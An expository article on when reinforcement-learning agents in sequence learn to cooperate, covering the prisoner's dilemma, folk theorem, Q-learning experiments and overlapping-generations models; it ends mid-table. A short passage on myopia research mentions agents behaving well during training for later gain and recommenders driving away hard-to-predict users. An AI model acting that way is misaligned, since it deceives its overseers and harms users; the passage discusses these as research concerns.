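# Cooperation between reinforcement-learning agents that act or train one after another

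## The problem: each agent inherits what the last one did

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase its numerical score, the reward. When several agents act or train one after another, earlier ones can change the conditions that later ones face. An agent usually has to give up some of its own reward to leave good conditions, and its successor gets the benefit. Researchers in game theory, multi-agent learning and AI safety have studied when agents learn to make this sacrifice and when they learn to avoid it.

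A small model captures the problem. Picture a line of agents, each with two possible actions. An agent can cooperate, which costs it c and gives the next agent a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Or it can defect, which means keeping c and passing nothing on. Write aₜ = 1 if agent t cooperates and aₜ = 0 if it defects. Its reward is then

rₜ = b·aₜ₋₁ − c·aₜ

The first term is what the agent inherits and cannot change. The second is the reward it loses through its own choice. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, agent t receives the following rewards:

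| | Agent t cooperates | Agent t defects |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor cooperated | 1/2 | 1 |
| Predecessor defected | −1/2 | 0 |

In a line of cooperators, every agent after the first gets a reward of 1/2, and in a line of defectors everyone gets 0. The highest reward, 1, goes to a defector who follows a cooperator. Whatever its predecessor did, agent t gains 1/2 by defecting. But one defection in a cooperating line lowers the successor's reward by 1, so the line's total falls by 1/2. The first agent receives nothing from a predecessor, and the last agent's cooperation benefits no one. Ten agents who all cooperate earn 4 in total, and they would earn 4.5 if the tenth defected.

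The numbers come from a test for learning algorithms introduced in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Every number in that paper's table is lower by 1/2, which doesn't change how the actions compare.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The table has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game-theoretic model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. In the version in DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, both serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Whatever the other suspect does, testifying takes one year off a suspect's own sentence and adds two to the other's. Staying silent therefore means giving up c = 1 year of freedom so that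 the other suspect gains b = 2.

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (temptation, for defecting against a cooperator), R (reward, for mutual cooperation), P (punishment, for mutual defection) and S (sucker, for cooperating with a defector). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the ordering T > R > P > S. In the cost-and-benefit model the four values are b, b − c, 0 and −c, so the ordering holds whenever b > c > 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The same entry gives a milder example in which Bill and Rose each own a cap worth V to its owner and kV to the other person, with k > 1. Someone who gives a cap away loses V, and the other person gains kV.

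This prisoner's dilemma is a special case because its payoffs split into a cost and a benefit, so defecting gains a player exactly c whether the other player cooperates or defects. In the general definition, the two gains can differ. Biologists call the special case the donation game. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks and can donate it at a cost c.

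Influence runs only one way in the line of agents, unlike in these stories. The suspects affect each other, as do Bill and Rose, but agent t affects only agent t + 1, which can neither reward nor punish agent t. The folk theorem, which shows that the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation in repeated games, therefore doesn't apply unless the agents somehow meet again.

### How a learner arrives at one action or the other

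Dominance arguments describe what a player would do if it calculated its best action in advance. A reinforcement learner instead starts with some policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and adjusts that rule according to the rewards that follow. Possible policies for the line include "always defect", "copy the predecessor" and "cooperate seven times in ten". A table can hold the policy for a problem this small, but engineers use a neural network for larger ones.

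Learners usually aim at more than the next reward. They aim at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no fixed end and gives more weight to sooner rewards. It also reflects an assumption that the interaction stops at the next step with probability 1 − γ. A learner with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning it values only the immediate reward.

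If the agent that cooperates now also acts next, it receives the benefit b itself. Cooperating then changes its return by γb − c, which is positive exactly when γ exceeds c/b. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the threshold is 1/2, which corresponds to an expected lifetime of about two steps. At γ = 0.9, steady cooperation after a cooperative start gives a return of 5. A single defection followed by renewed cooperation raises the present reward from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the next one from 1/2 to −1/2, for a return of 4.6. At γ = 0.4, the same defection gives a return 0.1 higher than steady cooperation. If a different agent acts next, the term γb disappears, and cooperating lowers the first agent's return by c whatever the value of γ.

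An episode is the period of interaction over which a learner adds up its rewards. When it ends, the environment normally resets, so nothing done in one episode can affect the score in another. A line of agents breaks that assumption if each agent's turn is a separate episode. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about agents that care only for the present, gives an example in which an action changes the next episode's reward. A commenter objected that this "seems very weird". The reply was that the example breaks the independence of episodes on purpose, because a designer needs that to test whether a supposedly short-sighted learner really is short-sighted.

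Two families of algorithm recur in the experiments. Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, as a running estimate of the return. After every step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. The situation is the predecessor's action, which the learner can see. With γ = 0, the estimates after a cooperator approach 1 for defecting and 1/2 for cooperating. After a defector, they approach 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the learner settles on defection. If γ = 0.9 and the learner also acts next, the estimates after a cooperator approach 4.6 for defecting and 5 for cooperating.

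Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises the expected return, using value estimates only as an aid or not at all. Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, one of the simplest, on a policy consisting of a single number, which a formula converts into a probability of defecting. Let p be the probability of cooperating. The expected present reward is b·aₜ₋₁ − c·p, and its slope in p is −c whatever the predecessor did, so training on that reward alone lowers p. If the return also includes the next reward, and the same learner receives it, the slope becomes γb − c. This is positive when γb > c, the same threshold as for Q-learning.

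### What "in sequence" can mean

All of this turns on who stands in the next place, and the phrase "agents in sequence" leaves that open.

The successive agents may be a single learner that meets the results of its own earlier episodes. In the test by Krueger and colleagues, the agent plays each round against its past self. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a similar set-up, in which pressing a button gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Not pressing it is cooperation, because the agent gives up c = 1 now to avoid a loss of b = 10 in the next episode. In such cases, the learner may itself benefit later from helping. Arguments about where an episode ends, or about agents that seek reward beyond the current episode, depend on treating the successive agents as one learner.

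The agents may instead be separate learners that train one after another, each with its own policy and reward, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. Krueger and colleagues produced something close to this with a technique they call context swapping. They ran several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moved them between copies during training. Different learners therefore occupy each copy in turn, and a learner that cooperates there leaves the gain to the next one. Arguments about old agents that overlap with new ones, learners that shape what their successors learn, and generations of language models all require distinct learners. Giving an agent a share of its successor's reward is also mainly useful with distinct learners, because a single learner that looks far enough ahead already has such a share.

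The agents may instead take turns within a single episode. They all exist at once, and if each gets more than one turn, agent t may be affected by how agent t + 1 responds. Repayment and punishment then become possible, so the theory of repeated games applies to this reading. Experiments often use a similar setup in which both players move at the same time in each round but remember earlier rounds. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) play games of 100 rounds and observe what both players did in the previous round. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) includes a version with no fixed end, where a player's strategy consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Its rewards are 1, −1, 2 and 0, so b = 2 and c = 1.

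An agent's choice tends to match its neighbour's because both run much the same policy. This gives another argument for cooperation, which can apply under any of these readings. The agents must be similar for the argument to work, but they don't have to meet.

In the well-known term "sequential social dilemma", "sequential" refers to a series of actions by agents playing at the same time, rather than to agents that follow one another. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that nobody cooperates in a real dilemma by a single act. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Leaving the rival alone counts as cooperation and frequent firing as defection, and either one is a pattern across hundreds of moves. They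 therefore sorted whole policies into a cooperating set and a defecting set, played them against each other, and measured the long-run payoffs. A game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state, those payoffs satisfy R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, together with at least one of T > R (greed) and P > S (fear).

Mixing up the two senses can lead to wrong predictions. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in Gathering, probably because removing a rival brings no immediate reward but later lets the agent collect apples undisturbed. In the line of agents, defection is rewarded at once and helping is rewarded later, so a higher discount factor would make defection less likely, if it has any effect. The "Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma" in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) can cause the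 same confusion, because it also refers to choices that extend over many actions and can be more or less cooperative.

### Wanted and unwanted cooperation

Most of this research treats cooperation as the goal. For example, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes to increase cooperation. Krueger and colleagues instead wanted their learner to defect, because it is supposed to maximise present reward only. It fails their test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

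The test addresses a worry about systems such as news recommenders. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The second method may sacrifice some accuracy now for an easier audience later, and a learner that values only its current reward has no incentive to try it. *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise aims for agents that "robustly press the button". Its concern is deception, which it describes as giving up reward now for reward later. For example, an agent might behave well during training because of what it can gain afterwards.

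The aims of encouraging and preventing cooperation are compatible, because "cooperation" in the model means only that one agent gives up c so that a later one receives b. The formula leaves out the effects on everyone other than these agents. People will probably be glad if the benefit is a clean workspace, but if it is a more predictable set of users, the later agent gains and the users may well lose. Designers can use the same formula for either aim, depending on which side of the threshold they want the agents to be on.

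That threshold is c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit it produces. An agent in a one-way chain gets nothing in return for helping, so each route to cooperation has to supply a substitute for that return. The substitute can be weight on future reward, a chance of meeting again, a tendency for neighbours to choose alike, or a stake in the successor's score. In this model, it has to exceed c/b when measured on a suitable scale.

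Evolutionary biologists use the inverse ratio, b/c. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives the critical value of b/c for cooperation to evolve as (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), where σ measures how much more often a population's structure brings together individuals with the same strategy than individuals with different ones. At σ = 3, the critical b/c is 2, which is a c/b of 1/2. A pay-it-forward game, in which an individual who receives help from one individual passes it on to another, is closer to the line of agents. When *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* raised b in simulations of such a game and held the other conditions fixed, the share of some kinds of cooperator grew clearly while that of others changed much less, so how much a favourable ratio helps depends on the strategy.

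The button has a c/b of only 0.1, so a learner whose return included rewards from the next episode would not press it even at γ = 0.2. At the same γ, it would still defect in the game with b = 1 and c = 1/2, where c/b is 0.5.

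## Repeated play between the same agents

An agent can gain from helping another if the other agent has a chance to return the help, which never happens in a one-way chain. Suppose two agents play together repeatedly, and in each round each can give up c of its own reward to give the other b. Each agent can base its action on what the other did in earlier rounds, so it can return help or retaliate against a refusal.

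### The folk theorem

Game theorists call a single round the stage game and the whole series the repeated game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The stage game has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. The repeated game can have many, and the folk theorem describes the payoffs they can produce. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it.

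Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, summarise folk theorems as showing that equilibria of the repeated game can produce every set of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes yields them on average. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

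In the cost-and-benefit model that amount is 0, because a player that defects always gets at least 0 and a hostile partner can hold it to 0 by defecting too. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, mutual cooperation gives each player 1/2 per round, so it qualifies. If one player always helps and the other helps in two rounds out of three, the first averages 1/6 per round and the second 2/3, so that arrangement also qualifies. Permanent mutual defection, which gives each player 0, qualifies as well.

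The theorem has three main premises. The same players must meet again, because otherwise they can't repay cooperation or punish defection. They must see each other's past moves, because punishment deters defection only if it is a response to defection. And they must care enough about later rounds for a future loss to outweigh a present gain.

### How much the future has to matter

The simplest threat is permanent. Under the strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. Let δ be the players' discount factor, or equally the chance that the game goes on for another round. Two grim-trigger players who keep cooperating each get R in every round, for a total of R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P ever after. Cooperating is at least as good if

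R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the defector's payoff in that round and its payoff in each round of punishment that follows. In the cost-and-benefit model, T = b, R = b − c and P = 0, so the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b.

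The threshold is the same as for a single learner that inherits its own help. If that learner defects, it loses b once, in the next step, a loss worth δb today. A player who defects against grim trigger loses b − c in every later round, a loss worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) today. Both losses equal c when δ = c/b. With b = 1, c = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 1. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 0.83 and defecting is still worth 1.

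The threat must also be credible. Once both players have started to defect forever, a player who went back to cooperating would lose c each round and gain nothing, so neither has a reason to stop defecting. An equilibrium is called subgame-perfect if, after every possible history, no player can gain by deviating from their strategy.

### When the players know the last round

Suppose the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Both players defect in round 10 because no later round remains in which anyone could punish them. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Defecting in round 9 therefore saves each player c without reducing their later payoffs, so both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and every earlier round. Each player ends up with 0, although steady cooperation would have given each of them 5.

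The argument that players won't cooperate in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma needs several premises, and cooperation can return if any of them fails. One premise is that the stage game has a unique equilibrium payoff for each player. Yang and Rinard give the standard result that, under this condition, every round of a subgame-perfect equilibrium is an equilibrium of the stage game. The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition, but some games don't. In one of their two-round examples, the row player can gain 1 in the first round by switching to a more profitable action. The stage game has one equilibrium that gives this player 3 and another that gives it 1, so the players can agree to play the first in round 2 if the row player doesn't switch and the second if it does. Switching would then lose the row player 2 in round 2, which is more than it gains in round 1. The players can't use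 this threat in the prisoner's dilemma because it has only one equilibrium.

The argument also depends on both players knowing which round is last. If the game instead continues after each round with probability δ, there is no known last round to start from, and the grim-trigger condition applies.

The argument also requires each player to be sure that the other is self-interested and reasons in the same way. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists uncertainty about the other player's preferences among the exceptions that allow cooperation in finite games. In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson worked out the best-known case, which involves tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

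A simplified version shows how little doubt is enough. Suppose a game has n rounds, and a player thinks that its partner plays tit-for-tat with probability x and otherwise always defects. The player could cooperate once to find out. If the partner cooperates too, it carries on cooperating and defects only in the last round. If the partner defects, it defects from then on. Compared with defecting throughout, this plan gains (n − 1)(b − c) against tit-for-tat and loses c against a defector. It therefore pays when

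x > c / [c + (n − 1)(b − c)]

For two rounds, the break-even chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is c/b. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, it is 1/n for n rounds, or 10% in a ten-round game and 1% in a hundred-round game. A self-interested partner then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because its first defection would reveal that it is self-interested. Kreps et al. showed that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game.

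In backward induction, players reason in advance about how the game will end. A learner can acquire the same behaviour only through experience, and only if it can tell the last round from the others. Whether it can do so depends on how its designers set up the episode.

### Defection is an equilibrium too

The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it gives no reason to expect learners to reach it. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium for every value of δ, because a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than to defect too.

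Economists have a measure of how strongly the uncertainty between these two equilibria favours defection. Imagine a player choosing once and for all between grim trigger and always defecting, who thinks the other will choose grim trigger with probability y. Grim trigger is the better choice in the cost-and-benefit model if

y > c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)]

With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the right-hand side is 1 at δ = 1/2, the lowest value at which cooperation is possible, so a player there would have to be certain that its partner would reciprocate before trying to cooperate. The required confidence falls to two-thirds at δ = 0.6 and one-ninth at δ = 0.9. A learner forms no such belief in advance, but it faces a similar difficulty because trying cooperation against a partner that currently defects brings an immediate loss.

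### What a learner has to remember

A threat can work on a learner only if the learner's partner is able to carry it out. Two probabilities for each player make this easier to see: p, the probability that it cooperates after the other player cooperated, and q, the probability that it cooperates after the other player defected. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines a player's reciprocity as r = p − q. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, so r = 1. Players who always cooperate or always defect have r = 0.

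Now consider the best reply to a partner with reciprocity r. Cooperating costs c now and raises the partner's chance of cooperating next round by r, which is worth δrb. The partner responds only to the latest move, so there is no further effect. Cooperating therefore pays exactly when

δr > c/b

A learner with no record of the last round must act the same way after cooperation as after defection, so its p and q are equal and r = 0. Its partner therefore has no reason to help it, however patient the partner is. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) lists only two memoryless strategies, always cooperate and always defect. A memoryless player could also cooperate with a fixed probability, such as 0.7, but that wouldn't give its partner an incentive to cooperate either.

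The learner's memory also has to include its partner's moves. A Q-learner that remembers both players' last moves has a table with four rows, one for each combination of those moves. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, point out that many early studies let learners remember only their own previous action. Such a learner could alternate between cooperating and defecting, but it can't respond to what its partner did.

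### Which strategies survive learning

A table with four rows and two actions allows 16 deterministic strategies. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) cites earlier proofs that only three of them can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift. A player using win-stay lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise.

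How far ahead must learners look for each of these to last? Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived conditions for Q-learning and for actor-critic learning, a policy-gradient method that uses value estimates as an aid. They proved that a combination of strategies is stable if every action it prescribes has a strictly higher expected return than the alternative, so that small disturbances to the learners' estimates die out. For the repeated donation game the conditions are:

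| Strategy | Cooperates after | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | both cooperated | γ > c/b |
| Win-stay lose-shift | both made the same choice | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Tit-for-tat | the partner cooperated | never |
| Always defect | nothing | always |

Grim trigger appears here in a version with one round of memory, so a chance return to mutual cooperation restarts it.

The second condition, γ(b − c) > c, comes from comparing a single defection with continued cooperation. Under win-stay lose-shift, a defector gets b in the first round. Because the players' actions differed, both defect in the next round and get 0. Their actions now match, so both then return to cooperation. Had the defector cooperated, it would have received b − c in both rounds. Defecting therefore gains c in the first round and loses b − c in the next, which is discounted by γ. The punishment lasts only one round,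 so a learner has to give that round more weight than it would under a permanent punishment.

With b = 1 and c = 1/2, c/(b − c) equals 1, so win-stay lose-shift can't be stable at any discount factor below 1. With b = 5 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.2 for grim trigger and 0.25 for win-stay lose-shift. Win-stay lose-shift needs a higher discount factor, but it copes better with mistakes. Geng and colleagues found that grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare, while win-stay lose-shift stays stable. Grim trigger probably becomes unstable because a very patient learner stuck in mutual defection has something to gain by trying cooperation, in case its partner happens to explore at the same moment.

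Tit-for-tat fails because a learner trained against it learns a different strategy. Since r = 1, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every round if γ > c/b and to defect in every round otherwise. A learner with γ > c/b whose partner plays tit-for-tat will therefore stop retaliating, and the partner can then exploit it.

The result changes when agents learn which strategy to use instead of which action to take. In another simulation by Geng and colleagues, a population chose among 100 strategies defined by p and q, with b = 5 and c = 1. Always defect became the most common strategy at first, followed by tit-for-tat and then by generous tit-for-tat (p = 0.99, q = 0.24), which cooperates after about a quarter of defections. The most common strategy then cycled through generous tit-for-tat, always cooperate and a strategy close to the reverse of tit-for-tat, but the cooperation rate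 stayed near one.

### Q-learners and people in the same game

Stability conditions identify the outcomes that learners can sustain, but experiments are needed to find out which outcomes they reach. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had both Q-learners and people play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and the reward R for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. The discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which made twelve versions of the game. With these payoffs, the grim-trigger condition gives minimum discount factors of 0.72 for R = 32, 0.4 for R = 40 and 0.08 for R = 48. An equilibrium with cooperation therefore exists in every version except the one with R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.5.

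In the main experiment, two Q-learners with one round of memory trained against each other, exploring less over time. Training stopped when neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The researchers then measured how often the pair cooperated over the next 1,000 rounds, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each version. Their data on people combined earlier laboratory results with new sessions involving 240 participants. A random draw decided whether each game continued, so the discount factor became the probability of continuing.

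The cooperation rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Discount factor | R = 32: learners / people | R = 40: learners / people | R = 48: learners / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Both groups generally cooperated more as the discount factor and R rose, in line with theory. But meeting the grim-trigger condition was far from enough to make the learners cooperate. With R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, the discount factor is well above the threshold of 0.4, and a player would need to be only 27% sure that its partner will play grim trigger to prefer that strategy to always defecting. People cooperated 60% of the time in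 that game, while the learners almost never did.

Kasberger and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference between the two groups to their histories. People come to the laboratory after a lifetime of dealing with others and can guess at a partner's intentions. The learners started with nearly arbitrary estimates and had to discover by chance that cooperation could benefit them, while their partner was also changing. The comparison covers only simple tabular Q-learning, so learners with richer representations might do better.

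People and the learners also sustained cooperation in different ways. When the discount factor was at least 0.9 and R at least 40, the tit-for-tat and grim-trigger families accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The learners hardly ever used grim trigger. Some learned tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, and many learned a strategy that economists had not documented, which the researchers call win-shift lose-shift. A player using it cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. At R = 48 this was the learners' most common strategy, with a 56% share at a discount factor of 0.9 and 64% at 0.95. Its spread explains why the learners cooperated slightly less at the higher discount factor.

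Win-shift lose-shift is never an equilibrium. A player who defects when its partner cooperates would get 50 instead of R, and both would return to the same point in the cycle two rounds later. The learners fell into the pattern while they were both defecting. Repeated payoffs of 25 gradually lowered their estimate for defecting below their estimate for cooperating. If both then switched at about the same time, they received R and the switch looked like a success. Their estimates of what would follow a one-sided defection were often out of date, so they didn't discover the better option before exploration ended.

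Longer memory made little difference to cooperation rates, which depended much more on R and the discount factor. Learners that remembered two or three rounds used more variants of tit-for-tat, but they cooperated more in some versions and less in others.

### Exploration and learning speed

A learner has to sometimes try actions that seem inferior, or it can't find out that its estimates have become wrong. The amount of this exploration can help or harm cooperation, and it can also lead agents to cooperate when they have no incentive to.

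Geng and colleagues found an example of the last kind in the one-shot donation game, where the learners have no memory and defecting is always better by c. Each learner updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. While both defect, the estimate for defecting sinks, and the estimate for cooperating, which they rarely try, stays close to its old value. Two learners with the same starting estimates then switch back to cooperating together. If those estimates are optimistic enough, the learners can settle into cooperating more often than defecting, provided that the exploration rate ε satisfies

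(1 − ε)² > c/b

For b = 2 and c = 1, this means exploring less than about 29% of the time. The cooperation disappears once the learners explore enough to correct their estimates. Cooperation between trained agents is therefore weak evidence that they have learned to reward and punish each other. A better test is to make one of them defect and see how the other responds.

More exploration had mixed effects in the comparison with people. Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of random visits to each entry in the table from 20 to 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.95, the learners then cooperated slightly more than people did for R = 40 and R = 48, but 92% of them learned to always defect for R = 32, even though win-stay lose-shift was an equilibrium. Extensive exploration apparently leads learners to cooperate when the incentive to do so is strong and to defect when it is weaker.

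An algorithm in a changing environment may have to keep exploring for as long as it runs, in which case its strategy never settles. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measured the share of time that pairs of Q-learners spend in each combination of strategies. They reasoned that a combination lasts longer when the gap between the estimates for the best and second-best actions is wide, because random fluctuations are then less likely to reverse their order. A rule that compares these gaps for win-stay lose-shift and always defect predicted well which kind of strategy would dominate in their simulations. Cooperative strategies dominated for some settings, so Q-learners can cooperate even if they never stop exploring.

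Fluctuations also help explain how learners escape defection even though it is always stable. In Geng and colleagues' simulations of repeated play, learners with γ = 0.999 began by defecting in every situation and moved to win-stay lose-shift. Each update used a limited batch of experience, and chance differences between batches added noise to the estimates. This noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In a related game where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round, learners escaped defection faster with smaller batches.

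Studies disagree about whether slow learning helps cooperation. Ding and colleagues found that two Q-learners reached win-stay lose-shift and a high level of cooperation if they had a high discount factor and a low learning rate α, which made them retain past experience. Otherwise, they came to tolerate their partner's defections, and cooperation eventually collapsed. The review by Zheng and colleagues also associates cooperation with valuing both past experience and future reward. But in the games most favourable to cooperation, Kasberger and colleagues found that about 70% of learners always defected at the lowest learning rate tested, 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates. Ding and colleagues kept exploration constant, so slow learners had time to correct their estimates, whereas those in Kasberger and colleagues' experiment may have stopped exploring before they could do so.

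### When the environment does the punishing

Agents that share an environment can affect each other's future without remembering each other's moves. Geng and colleagues analysed a donation game with two states, in which helping is worth more in the productive state than in the degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. If helping costs c and provides a benefit of b₁ in the productive state and b₂ in the degraded one, cooperating in both states is stable when the discount factor γ > c/(b₁ − b₂). With b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Because the state depends on whether anyone has defected, learners can sustain unconditional cooperation, which they can't do through reciprocity alone.

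Much of the same team then studied how exploration affects learning in games of this kind, known as stochastic games. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, used actor-critic learners that receive a bonus for keeping their policies random. The strength of the bonus, η, sets the amount of exploration. For two actions, a learner's preference z can be written as the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. It changes at the rate

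D − ηz

where D is the difference in expected return between cooperating and defecting. Without exploration, every past advantage of defecting stays in z. With exploration, old advantages fade over a time of about 1/η, so a learner keeps a strong preference for defecting only if defecting continues to pay.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, b was 5 and c was 1. Any defection moved both agents to a degraded state where they received nothing and had a 5% chance of leaving in each round. At γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the agents learned to cooperate from about half of the possible starting policies and to defect from the rest. At η = 1.5, they learned to cooperate from every starting policy that gave both actions some chance. At still higher values of η, exploration also weakened the preference for cooperating, and cooperation declined. Moderate exploration helped the agents stop defecting,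 but this benefit depends on an existing incentive to cooperate, which here came from the future rewards of the prosperous state.

### Changing partners

Most of these learners trained with one partner throughout. Kasberger and colleagues also tried groups of ten learners, reshuffling the pairs after each repeated game as they did with people. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at a discount factor of 0.95 with R = 40 or R = 48. Win-shift lose-shift vanished, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The larger groups needed longer training, which may account for some of the change. Still, the result suggests that much of the cooperation in fixed pairs depended on two learners adapting to each other.

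Reputation can partly replace a fixed partner. Geng and colleagues modelled a population in which a player gains a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing, and others see that reputation with probability w. Helping only players with a good reputation is stable against always defecting when γw > c/b. In a simulated population of 100 with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.9, agents that always refused players with a bad reputation learned to help those with a good one. The return for helping comes from strangers, but a player that leaves after its turn cannot receive it.

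## When agents leave and successors take their place

An agent in a one-way chain acts once and leaves, so neither retaliation nor reputation can affect its reward.

### Why defection is dominant in a one-way chain

Suppose agent t knows some history of earlier actions and cooperates with probability p after seeing it. Its expected reward is

b·aₜ₋₁ − c·p

The predecessor has already acted, so agent t can't change the first term. The second term is smallest when p = 0. Agent t therefore does best by defecting after every possible history, whatever the other agents do.

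Letting successors see more history makes no difference. Even if every agent has a complete record and refuses to cooperate once anyone has defected, agent 5 can defect and keep the c it saves, because agent 6's defection in response harms agent 7.

This argument is stronger than backward induction because agent 5 doesn't have to predict anyone, whereas backward induction can fail if a player has even a small doubt about the other's motives. The proof assumes that agent 5's reward contains only its own benefit and cost, and that its choice doesn't affect the other agents' choices.

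### Supporting the old

The result changes if the successor's action affects the agent. Economists have a standard example in the consumption-loan model, which Paul Samuelson published in 1958. Agents live for two periods, with a perishable good when young and nothing when old, and the young can support the old. In a simple version, agent t decides once, when young, whether to pay c to give its old predecessor b. When agent t is old, it depends on agent t + 1:

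rₜ = b·aₜ₊₁ − c·aₜ

Agents now help those before them in the line. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, each agent gets 1/2 if everyone gives and 0 if nobody does.

One obvious rule is for each agent to give if its predecessor gave and refuse if its predecessor refused. While everyone gives, an agent that refused would get 0 instead of 1/2. But suppose agent 5 refuses. If agent 6 follows the rule and refuses too, agent 7 will refuse agent 6, which ends up with 0. If agent 6 gives anyway, agent 7 gives too, and agent 6 gets 1/2. Agent 6 therefore does better by not punishing agent 5. If agent 5 foresees this, it can refuse and get 1 instead of 1/2.

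A rule based on standing removes the problem. Agents give only to predecessors in good standing, and the first old agent starts in good standing. Every later agent earns good standing by giving to a predecessor in good standing or withholding from one in bad standing. Any other choice puts it in bad standing. The table shows an agent's reward under each rule if its successor follows that rule.

| Rule and situation | Agent gives | Agent withholds |
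|---|---|---|
| Copying, predecessor gave | 1/2 | 0 |
| Copying, predecessor refused | 1/2 | 0 |
| Standing, predecessor in good standing | 1/2 | 0 |
| Standing, predecessor in bad standing | −1/2 | 1 |

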